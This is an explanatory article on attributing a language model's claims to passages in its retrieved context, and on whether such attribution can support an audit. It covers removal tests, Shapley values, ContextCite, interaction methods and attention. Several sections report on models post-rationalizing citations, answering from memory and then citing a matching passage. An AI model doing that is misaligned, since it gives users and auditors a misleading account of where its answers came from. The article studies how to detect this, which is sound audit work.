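# Attributing a language model's claims to passages in its context, and whether the results can support an audit

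## What was retrieved, what was used and what supports the claim

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the text given to a language model led it to make a particular statement. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Many products supplement what the model learned in training, its prior knowledge, by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and giving them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a model draw on documents newer or more authoritative than its training material, and it gives readers something to check the answer against. However, it does not show whether a given statement came from those passages, or from which of them, and an auditor, regulator or court that has to account for the answer afterwards may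 need to know.

### How a passage reaches the answer

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for questions about British government guidance, is a large public system of this kind. The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs it and added it to the GOV.UK app in May 2026 (*GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). Before anyone asks a question, software splits each page into chunks, which are coherent sections that keep their headings, and a separate model converts each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning. GDS estimated in *DSIT*, the official record of the system from October 2025, that the store held about 100,000 pages in roughly 700,000 chunks.

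The system converts each question into numbers in the same way and looks for the chunks closest to it in meaning. A re-ranking step then reorders the chunks. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), this step favours more current and relevant types of document. The system passes the selected chunks to the model, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. The model's context is all the text it receives before it answers, including the retrieved passages, the developer's instructions, any results from tools and often the earlier messages in the conversation.

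The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the system picks one, and that token joins the text on which the next step depends. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the choice of the i-th token as

rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where C is the supplied text, Q the question and r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ the answer so far. The probability of a whole statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nothing in this procedure marks a source. Every earlier token is an input to every later step, so in a weak sense the model uses the entire context each time. It never stops to look up a passage, and it leaves no receipt showing which passage made "90" more likely than "30" at the moment when the number was due.

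A span is a marked stretch of the context, from a few words to a paragraph. A claim is one checkable statement in the output. The retrieval log stores which passages the system fetched and gave to the model. GDS keeps users' questions, the answers and the details of individual model responses for 12 months. Most audits would have to start from a log of this general kind, provided it preserves the text as the model received it.

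### Three questions about one claim

In an invented example, a person asks a benefits assistant how long they have to apply, and the assistant replies, "You must claim within 90 days." The log contains five passages.

- Passage A is the regulation in force: "The claimant must make a claim within 90 days of becoming entitled."
- Passage B is an old leaflet, which the department has withdrawn but never removed from the index: "You have 90 days to claim."
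- Passage C concerns a different benefit: "You must claim within 30 days."
- Passage D explains that the office may accept a late claim for a good reason. It contains no figure.
- Passage E lists office addresses and opening hours.

An auditor can ask whether a passage was available to the model, whether it influenced the claim, and whether it supports the claim.

The log may not show exactly what text was available to the model. A passage can appear among the search results without reaching the model whole. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a system for auditing answers drawn from several documents, capped each document at 900 characters in the prompt, and a cap like this could cut off a deadline in the tenth sentence of a regulation. A list of passages also omits the rest of the context. If the user had written "I heard it was 90 days" two messages earlier, the model could have taken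 the figure from there. A passage missing from the log may also have influenced the answer, because the model could have seen the same public regulation in training.

Influence is the causal effect of a span on a claim. A span influences a claim if the model would have been less likely to make the claim had the span been absent or different. Support is a relation between two texts. A passage supports a claim if a reader who had only that passage would accept that the claim follows from it. Support doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The withdrawn leaflet supports the 90-day claim as plainly as the regulation does, and would still support it if the law changed.

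Influence and support can combine in four ways, and each would lead an auditor to a different conclusion.

| Relation of passage to claim | In the example | What an auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced the claim and supports it | The model took the figure from A | The answer rests on the rule in force, and a citation to A is sound |
| Influenced the claim but does not support it | C shaped the wording "You must claim within" | Harmless if only the phrasing came from C; otherwise a sign that the model misread a passage or mixed up two benefits |
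| Supports the claim but did not influence it | A lay in the context while the figure came from B or from training | The claim passes a fact check, but the regulation was not its source |
| Neither influenced the claim nor supports it | E, the opening hours | The passage has no bearing, and a citation to it would be wrong on both counts |

Support without influence is the hardest case to notice. The log and the answer can be identical whether the model drew on the regulation, the leaflet, both or its training, and a fact check against passage A succeeds every time. But suppose that Parliament later shortens the limit to 60 days and somebody updates the regulation in passage A but not the leaflet in passage B. An assistant that had relied on the regulation would probably change its answer, while one that had relied on the leaflet or its training might keep telling people that they have 90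 days. These outcomes are uncertain because the update creates a conflict between A and B, and a measurement of influence made on the old context does not show how the model would resolve it.

Identifying a passage that influenced a claim can be useful even if the passage doesn't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misinterprets a fact in its context and produces a false statement. A search for supporting passages may find none, but a search for influential passages would lead the investigator to the sentence that the model misread.

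### Why a fact check cannot stand in for influence

Public descriptions of these systems often imply that the pages available to the model influenced its answer. In its record, GDS promises that users can see the pages that "have informed the answer". According to the help page *About GOV.UK Chat*, each answer comes with links to the pages "it uses". GDS does instruct the model to ignore its training data, but that instruction is just another part of the context and is not guaranteed to work. GDS also uses a language model to judge groundedness, the requirement that answers strictly follow the retrieved content. Comparing an answer with a set of pages measures whether the pages support the answer, not whether the model used them.

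Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Cited but Unused* that a citation implies both that the model got the statement from the cited text and that the text supports it. If a model answers from memory and then picks a passage because it agrees with the answer, the citation will pass a test of support even though the answer didn't come from that passage. In an experiment, they replaced a figure throughout the retrieved passages with a false one, asked the question again, and counted the answer as coming from memory if it still gave the original figure. A standard program for judging whether one text follows from another failed to separate the memory answers from the rest on any of the six models.

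That result is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. The edit had removed the remembered figure from the passages, so a good support check should have caught the mismatch. The program's failure to do so suggests mainly that it handles numbers badly. The argument doesn't depend on such an experiment, because in ordinary, unedited documents the passage and the remembered answer agree, and even a perfect support check would find no mismatch.

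Faizan and Alharthi tried to measure the layers separately. In their worked example, a small model had to decide whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. They then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn and regenerated the answer each time. They labelled one cited document as having little influence and seven uncited documents as influential.

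The labels deserve some caution. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much the wording and citations changed when a document was removed. The ten scores averaged 0.97, so none can be much below 0.65, and removing even the "weak" document altered the output heavily. The cut-off between weak and influential was also relative, normally the median of the same ten scores. The case does show that an output can have clean citations and still be sensitive to documents it doesn't cite. It doesn't show which documents led the model to the nationality claim, as opposed to the words around it.

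### Contributive and corroborative attribution

Researchers long used "attribution" for both relations. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separated them in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They call support corroborative attribution and define it with a function that returns 1 if a source corroborates a stretch of the output and 0 if it does not. They list three common standards: a word-for-word match, a valid paraphrase, and entailment, where the statement follows from the source. Passage A does not match "You must claim within 90 days" word for word, but it entails that statement if the reader takes "you" to be a claimant. The same sources would corroborate this sentence if a different model had produced it, which is the formal reason support cannot reveal influence.

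Contributive attribution measures how much a source influenced the output, and it depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues first define it for training data, scoring a source's importance to the output between 0 and 1 by comparing the model with one trained without that source. In an appendix, they extend the definition to context by comparing the output with what the model would have produced without the source. ContextCite uses this version.

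The comparison can still concern either the probability of the original words or the meaning of the answer. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the second with a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A source counts as contributing if removing it changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters". In the benefits case, deleting the leaflet might lower the probability of the 90-day sentence from, say, 0.96 to 0.80 while the assistant still gives 90 days, so the leaflet would have influence only by the probability standard.

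### What makes a citation faithful

Citations are where users meet these distinctions. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation of a document for a statement faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. the document is among those that the model retrieved as context;
2. the document supports the statement;
3. the document had a causal impact on the statement.

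For a citation to pass, the cited passage must have been available to the model, support the claim and have influenced the answer. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 praises Berlin's night-life. If the model reads the answer in document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knows the answer and attaches document 1 afterwards because it matches, the text is the same, but the citation is correct and unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the model attaches document 2 only because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is also incorrect. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) is one of several attempts to measure how often models post-rationalize, and the rates vary with the model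 and the test.

Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, and it is hard to apply to the 90-day example, where passages A and B contain the same figure. If the model would have answered "90 days" from either passage alone, deleting only one of them changes almost nothing, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither had a causal impact. The third condition also sets no minimum for that impact. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to choose a test and a threshold, and two auditors who choose differently can disagree about the same citation without either having made a mistake.

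### Partial attribution and what an audit would ask of it

Partial attribution provides evidence about which spans influenced which claims, but deliberately leaves out the internal computation that connects them. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied that computation in an eight-billion-parameter model by swapping internal signals between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. They found that whether the model attached a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the document and the question, and that this process could run in parallel with producing the answer.

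They conclude from this that faithfulness can't be observed from inputs and outputs, so an auditor must examine the model's internals. The premise holds for a single finished transcript, where faithful and unfaithful answers can look alike. It holds less well when an experimenter can change the context and run the model again, because a model that answered faithfully and one that didn't can then give different answers. Partial attribution depends on such experiments, although some of its methods also use signals from inside the model. The value of this evidence in an audit depends on five requirements.

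Anyone using an attribution method must state the question it is meant to answer. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the user specifies the quantity they explain, what stays fixed, which output is being explained, how the model generates it, and which inputs may receive credit. For the benefits claim, the passage that led to the figure 90 can differ from the one that led to the sentence, because passage C may have shaped the sentence without contributing to the figure. If a report gives C a high score without stating the question, readers may wrongly conclude that the figure came from C.

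An audit needs an attribution method with known rates of two errors, naming a passage that had no influence and missing one that did. Measuring these rates requires cases in which the true source is known, which are hard to find. Abbas and colleagues created such cases by editing numbers, then had three people label 120 items without seeing the automatic labels. The majority agreed with the automatic labels in 82.8% of the cases it could decide, so the automatic labels contain some error. They also cover only claims with a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, which includes the 90-day claim.

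Attribution results must be repeatable to support an audit. Worledge and colleagues call a system consistent if separate runs on the same material produce attribution sets that differ, on average, by no more than a small stated amount. They stress this property for decisions that someone must document. Methods such as ContextCite, which delete random selections of passages and estimate scores from the results, may rank the same two passages in a different order on different runs unless they use enough samples.

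An audit must resist manipulation by people with an interest in the outcome. Faizan and Alharthi point out that an adversary who can neither alter a document nor forge a signature may still influence an answer by affecting what the system retrieves. An operator could also manipulate the audit itself, hiding reliance on the withdrawn leaflet by placing three copies of it in the index so that deleting any one copy would barely change the answer.

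Finally, the method must be able to return "undetermined". Abbas and colleagues discarded between 19% and 24% of their records because the answer contained neither the original figure nor the substitute, and they call it an open problem to separate what a model knew from what it used. Faizan and Alharthi warn that a "low influence" label does not prove that a document had no effect, since the probabilities can shift while the visible answer stays the same. For the 90-day claim, the evidence may show only that the figure came from A or B, not which one. A method that must always name one passage would turn that finding into a false statement about the regulation or the leaflet.

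## Measuring influence by removing passages

A removal test is one way to find out whether a passage influenced a claim. The experimenter deletes the passage from the context and has the model score the original claim instead of writing a new answer. The model reads the shortened context, the question and the claim, and outputs the probability of each token in the claim given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the claim under the shortened context, which the experimenter compares with its probability under the full context.

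Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If S is any selection of passages from the context, its value is

v(S) = log p(claim | S, question, answer so far)

where the logarithm is natural and the part of the answer before the claim stays fixed. The influence of a span is the drop in v that follows its deletion. A drop of 0.69 means that the claim became half as likely, and a drop of 2.20 that it became a ninth as likely. The drop can also be negative. Deleting passage C, which offers 30 days as a rival figure, might make "90 days" more likely.

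An auditor can separate a passage's influence on the figure from its influence on the phrasing by scoring "90" alone, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the test for any unbroken stretch of the answer. Getting the probabilities that the test requires is harder. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that commercial models reached over the internet typically don't return the probabilities of text that the user supplies. Most of the experiments below therefore use open models, which anyone can download and run. To audit a closed service, an auditor would need the operator's help, or would have to regenerate the answer many times after each deletion and count how often the claim came back.

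### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out repeats the removal test for each passage in turn. In the benefits example, the experimenter scores the claim with all five passages in place, deletes A and scores it again, puts A back, deletes B, and so on. This takes six runs of the model.

Each score is the change that would have followed if that one passage had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. A department deciding whether to remove the old leaflet from its index needs this number. But Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that leave-one-out tests a passage only when all the others are present. A passage whose content also appears elsewhere can therefore score close to zero.

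### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with this by testing each passage in every possible company. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Imagine an empty context to which the experimenter adds the passages one at a time in random order, noting how much each one raises v on arrival. The Shapley value of passage i is its average contribution over all possible orders:

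φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of passages, the sum runs over every selection S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the passages in which exactly the passages in S come before i.

The scores add up to the difference in v between the full context and an empty one. Two passages that contribute equally, whichever other passages are present, get equal scores, and a passage that never changes v gets zero. These guarantees concern how the formula splits the total, and they hold for any v if the sum is computed exactly. Nematov and colleagues write that such guarantees generally fail for language models because log-probability is not additive across documents, but that claim seems too pessimistic. However, adding two passages' scores does not reliably predict the effect of deleting both.

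Computing the sum exactly requires a run for every selection of passages: 32 runs for five passages, 1,024 for ten and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. In practice, researchers run only a sample of the selections. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of ten runs per document, or runs every selection if that takes fewer runs. *TextGenSHAP*, by Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, uses techniques specific to language models to cut the time for scoring single tokens from hours to minutes, and for scoring whole documents to seconds.

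Nematov and colleagues measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. They took 100 questions from each of two datasets and gave the model ten documents per question, five of them relevant. This was few enough that they could still compute the exact values, which they compared with several approximations, each limited to 32, 64 or 100 evaluations. They found the approach promising, but report that it still has serious difficulty with documents that repeat, complete or reinforce one another.

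### How ContextCite turns random removals into scores

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the exhaustive search with a statistical fit. It works as follows.

1. Split the context into d sources, normally sentences.
2. Draw a random mask, a row of d ones and zeros in which each source has an even chance of staying, and delete the sources marked 0.
3. Compute the probability p of the original claim under what remains, and convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
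4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of masks.
5. Fit a linear formula, logit ≈ b + w₁m₁ + … + w_d m_d, where mᵢ is 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it went.
6. Read each weight wᵢ as the attribution score of source i.

A sum of weights can take any value, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Step 3 therefore converts the probability to a logit, which can also take any value.

The fit in step 5 uses LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which lets the method work with fewer removals than there are sentences. Ordinary regression has no unique solution in that case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

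In the main example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 removals were enough to fit a linear formula. Two sentences had most of the influence on the answer. When the researchers plotted the logits for random removals, the points fell into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent. Removing both sentences lowered the logit by nearly the sum of the drops from removing each alone, a pattern that a linear formula fits very well.

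The method depends on only a few sources mattering to each statement, and the evidence for this is incomplete. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as mattering if deleting it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. If two sentences gave the same fact, neither would pass this test, because the other would still be in the context. The count may therefore be too low when the context repeats facts, as search results often do.

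The fitted weights resemble Shapley values, which a related method, Kernel SHAP, estimates with the same kind of regression. Kernel SHAP gives extra weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing, whereas ContextCite weights all masks equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite picked out sources with a larger effect than Kernel SHAP did, especially when the number of removals was small.

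### How researchers score the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of quality, which later work has adopted. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the log-probability of the claim after deleting the k sources with the highest scores together:

log p(claim | full context) − log p(claim | context without the top k)

A method that finds more influential sources produces a larger drop. For k = 1, exact leave-one-out gives the best possible result by definition.

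The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores, not only the highest ones. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to evaluate methods that trace a model's outputs to its training data. The experimenter draws new random masks and predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sources it keeps. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, which compares only their rank order. It is 1 if the predictions put the masks in the right order and about 0 if they are unrelated to that order.

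In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about a whole Wikipedia article, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several documents, and CNN/DailyMail contains news articles to summarise. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out and with methods that need less computation, which use the model's attention weights, its gradients or text similarity. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all of them. Single words worked less well as sources than sentences, perhaps because a claim can depend on many words at once and words depend more strongly on each other.

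Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, repeated the measurement on Llama 3 8B and two newer models. ContextCite obtained these linear datamodeling scores:

| Model | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The results have held up, although they are lower on the largest of the three models. Every model also scores lowest on HotpotQA. A linear formula may fit badly when the model has to combine sentences, which would explain the low HotpotQA scores, but Trinh and colleagues did not test this. Of the other methods, TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential text, scored between 0.64 and 0.82, and TokenShapley, which assigns Shapley-style scores to single tokens, scored between 0.11 and 0.56.

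Neither measure checks the scores against independent knowledge of where a claim came from. As Trinh and colleagues warn, both measure the effects of removal, so they favour methods that work by removal, and the linear datamodeling score closely matches what ContextCite fits. A score of 0.97 is good evidence that the weights summarise the effects of deleting sentences at random. Whether they also describe influence correctly depends on how the passages relate to one another.

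### When passages repeat or complete each other

Suppose that only passages A and B affect the claim. In the first case, the regulation and the leaflet both give the figure of 90 days, and either one is enough for the model to make the claim. In the second case, passage A requires people to claim "within the standard period", passage B defines that period as 90 days, and the model needs both. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the scores are calculated from them.

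| | Either passage suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim with A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With only one of them | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| With neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0.02 | 2.20 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Weight of each passage in a linear fit on logits | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Leave-one-out compares the first two rows. The difference is about 0.02 in the first case (log 0.90 − log 0.88) and about 2.20 in the second (log 0.90 − log 0.10).

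With two passages, a passage's Shapley value is its average effect on the log-probability over the two orders in which the passages can be added. If either passage suffices, the first one added raises the log-probability by 2.17 and the second by 0.02, so each passage averages 1.10. If the model needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 2.20, so the average is again 1.10. The values match because the total increase is log 0.90 − log 0.10 in both cases, and the two passages are interchangeable within each case.

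The linear fit behaves the same way. The logits of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10 are 2.20, 1.99 and −2.20. If the fit uses all four selections equally and has no penalty, the weight of A is the average of its effect with B present and its effect with B absent. These effects are 0.20 and 4.19 in the first case and 4.39 and 0 in the second, so both averages are 2.20. ContextCite's penalty would shrink the weights a little, but equally in both cases.

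In the first case, the leave-one-out scores are 0.02 for the regulation and 0.02 for the leaflet. A claim that the model made from its training would have similar scores, so an auditor who has only these scores might wrongly conclude that the documents played no part. Shapley values and ContextCite avoid that mistake, but they give the leaflet the same score in both cases, even though it is redundant in the first and indispensable in the second. If the department withdraws the leaflet, the probability of the claim falls to 0.88 in the first case and to 0.10 in the second.

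A high linear datamodeling score doesn't rule this out. In the first case, the fitted weights put the probabilities for the four possible selections in the right order, so the score is a perfect 1.00, even though the formula predicts 0.73 instead of 0.88 when one passage is left. In the second case the score is 0.82. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear formula breaks down when many sources contain the same information, and they advise users to check the predictions against a few held-out removals, for example with the linear datamodeling score. Comparing the predicted and actual probabilities directly would be safer, because it would expose the error of 0.15 in the first case.

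Abbas and colleagues found signs of the same weakness when they tried to distinguish claims that came from the context from claims that came from memory. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random context claim above a random memory claim, so guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. ContextCite, which they ran on one model with 64 removals per claim, scored 0.507. They attribute this to redundancy. If the model can produce the same figure from another passage or from memory, the drop is small whatever the original source was.

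Published benchmarks may understate the problem, because some procedures for choosing test questions discard many of the questions that would reveal it. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks each part of a page, keeps the part whose removal most affects the answer, and discards ambiguous questions. It kept 68% of the 115 questions whose answer appeared only once on the page, but 37% of the 30 whose answer appeared more than once. Questions with a repeated answer fell from 21% of the set to 12%, so a method tested on the remaining questions would face fewer of the cases in which removal tests do worst.

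### Testing passages in groups

The information that separates the two cases is present in the four probabilities, and it disappears only when a method averages them into one number per passage. An experimenter can recover it by computing the interaction between A and B:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction is −2.15 if either passage suffices and +2.20 if the model needs both. A negative interaction means that the passages can substitute for each other, a positive one means that they work only together, and one near zero means that their effects are additive.

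With only a few retrieved passages, an auditor can test every combination. The five passages in the benefits example require 32 runs, as many as ContextCite used on its 98 sentences. With more passages, the auditor can save runs by using an ordinary check of support to find all those that state the same figure, then deleting them together. In the first case, this single extra run would show a drop of 2.20 for the pair, where leave-one-out showed 0.02 for each passage. This approach depends on finding every copy, including paraphrases and any copy in the user's messages.

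If the experimenter doesn't know in advance which spans belong together, the search becomes much larger, because 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs and about 152,000 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search feasible for inputs of up to about 1,000 parts. It relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter, and it chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Here, the important interactions correspond to the message. In one example, a model judges the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX attributes the effect to the pair.

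Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. In a context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but the sentences that support an answer are the ones that influenced the model only if it worked the answer out in the way the annotators expected.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input of 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of spans interacts, most of its subgroups do too, and that gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, learn this pattern from relatively few examples. They fitted these trees to the results of random masking, then extracted the interactions from them. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the model's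 behaviour 15% to 25% more faithfully than the kind of sparse linear fit that ContextCite uses. The linear fit, which has no term for interactions, stopped improving as they added more masks.

| Method | Runs for about 100 sentences | In the two cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 99 | Near zero if either passage suffices, high if both are needed |
| ContextCite | 32 | Same score |
| Sampled Shapley values, ten runs per sentence | 980 | Same score |
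| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,200 | Interactions of opposite sign |
| SPEX | 20,000 | Interactions of opposite sign |

SPEX can fail if many interactions matter at once, and Kang and colleagues concede that reading the interactions by hand is slow. For audits, a reasonable compromise is to use a method that needs little compute to find the few passages with high scores, add any others that contain the same facts, and then test every combination of passages on that short list.

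Another way to handle redundancy is to give all the credit to one copy. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* presents a method called RISE and tests it on prompts with repeated instructions and near-duplicate passages, using a measure that penalizes spreading credit across the copies instead of keeping it on one representative. This gives a tidier explanation but would serve an auditor poorly. If the two copies are the regulation in force and a withdrawn leaflet, the auditor needs to know that both were there and that the model could have relied on either.

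### Cheaper approximations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the computation needed for ContextCite at 32 times that of producing the original answer. This figure is probably too high for long answers, since a model can score a finished text in one pass but needs a pass for every token to write it. The runs with passages removed can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used to score every claim in the answer. Even so, an operator who scored every answer from a busy public service would pay for many times the computation of the service itself.

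*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) collects shortcuts for leave-one-out and measures what each one loses. It studies Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on questions from HotpotQA, whose contexts have about 41 sentences in ten paragraphs.

The safest shortcut is to reuse computation. The intermediate results that these models compute for a token depend only on the text before it, so if the experimenter deletes the thirtieth sentence, the results for the first 29 stay valid and can come from a cache. This halves the work in theory, but it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice. The scores changed only through rounding.

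A second way to reduce computation is to test paragraphs before sentences. The experimenter deletes each paragraph in turn, keeps the few with the largest drops, and tests single sentences only within those. For 40 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, with the best two kept, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a 3.75-fold reduction. The shortcut assumes that the drop for a paragraph is close to the sum of the drops for its sentences, and on HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97.

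Using a smaller proxy model of the same family to score the large model's answer saves the most computation. An 8-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.88. The proxy can also shortlist spans for the large model to score. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring spans included 85% of the spans that stood out in the large model's own scores. Proxies from a different family did somewhat worse.

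Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and scoring an answer then took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues report that agreement with the sentences people had marked as important fell by only 10%. They add that the shortcuts preserved this agreement better than agreement with the large model's own scores. The human markings show which sentences support the answer, not which ones influenced the model, so the 10% understates the loss in measuring influence. In the 2026 rerun, AttriBoT's linear datamodeling scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. With Llama 3 8B on TyDi QA, deleting AttriBoT's top-ranked source lowered the log-probability by 38.9, while deleting ContextCite's lowered it by 64.2. Exact leave-one-out ranks first the source whose deletion lowers the log-probability most, so the approximation, or the way Trinh and colleagues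 set it up, must have missed some of the most influential sentences.

All these shortcuts approximate the leave-one-out score, so they also underrate passages that repeat the same fact. Testing paragraphs first can worsen the problem. If the regulation and the leaflet are in different paragraphs and either is enough to support the claim, each paragraph has a drop of 0.02, and the search may discard both before testing any sentences. One more run, on the shortened context, can detect this. If the claim is much less likely there than under the full context, the search has discarded something that mattered.

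A proxy raises a different problem for an audit because its scores measure a passage's influence on the proxy rather than on the model being audited. The small model may not have learned the 90-day rule in training, so it may depend on the regulation more than the large one does. Proxy scores are useful for deciding which passages to test, but a finding about a particular answer should be based on runs of the model that produced it.

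### Deleting text or replacing it

Deleting a passage can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. If a claim about Charlie's travels then becomes less probable, the drop could come from the changed meaning of the third sentence as well as from the loss of the second.

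Deleting a whole passage usually leaves a natural input, because a retrieval system normally supplies a list of separate passages, and a list of four is as natural as a list of five. ContextCite instead deletes individual sentences, about half of them at a time. In the Antarctic example, a typical mask left about 49 scattered sentences, and the model may respond partly to how disjointed the text is. In a legal document, deleting a definition or an exception can also reverse the meaning of the remaining sentences.

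The alternative is to replace the text instead of deleting it. Kang et al. and Butler et al. substitute a mask marker for each missing part, which keeps a visible gap where the text was. This marker appears often in the training of models that learn to fill in blanks, such as the one they used to classify film reviews. For most models that generate text, it is an odd string, and an input full of such strings may be no more natural than one with sentences missing. Cohen-Wang et al. mention placeholders as an option but chose deletion.

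An experimenter can also substitute a different fact, as Abbas and colleagues did when they put false figures into the retrieved passages. This keeps the text fluent, but it tests something different from deletion. Deleting "90 days" shows how the model behaves without the figure, while changing it to "45 days" shows whether the model follows the passage when the passage contradicts what the model learned. If the experimenter changes the regulation but not the leaflet, the result also depends on how the model resolves the conflict between them.

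Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing any particular replacement. For one token of the prompt, they consider every token in the model's vocabulary that could have stood in its place. They weight each by how probable the model finds it given the rest of the prompt, and average the resulting probabilities of the response. The attribution score is

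log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

Replacing a token instead of deleting it keeps the prompt the same length, and the average gives little weight to implausible substitutes. But the exact calculation sums over the whole vocabulary for a single token, and the number of possible replacements grows exponentially with the number of tokens, so it is infeasible for a sentence or a passage. The experiments covered eight models and seven prompts.

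This averaging doesn't solve the problem of repeated facts. If the experimenter treats the "90" in the regulation as unknown while the leaflet still contains "You have 90 days to claim", the model will probably give 90 the highest probability of filling the gap. The average then stays close to the original probability, so the figure in the regulation gets a score near zero, as it does under leave-one-out.

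## Reading influence from inside the model

Removal tests are slow because the experimenter has to run the model again on every altered context. But while writing an answer, the model already computes numbers that link each new token to the earlier text. If some of these numbers predicted the effect of removing a passage, an auditor could skip most of the extra runs. But the auditor would usually need access to the model's internals, which operators of closed services rarely give.

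### Attention weights

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers and keep a list of numbers for each token at every layer. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single token. At each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across that token and all earlier ones, then collects information from them in proportion to their weights. Just before the benefits assistant writes "90", one head might put 60% of its weight on the "90" in passage A, while another puts nearly all of its weight on a comma.

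A token with a large attention weight may have little influence on the output, because the weight measures how much a head took from that token, and later components may not use the information. The weight also doesn't show where the information came from. After a few layers, the numbers at one token contain information from many others, so weight on the word "days" may carry the figure that came before it. Weights also cannot be negative. Passage C makes "90 days" less likely by offering a rival figure, but attention would give it a positive score like any other passage.

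In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution, they found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and that they could often swap in very different weights without changing the prediction.

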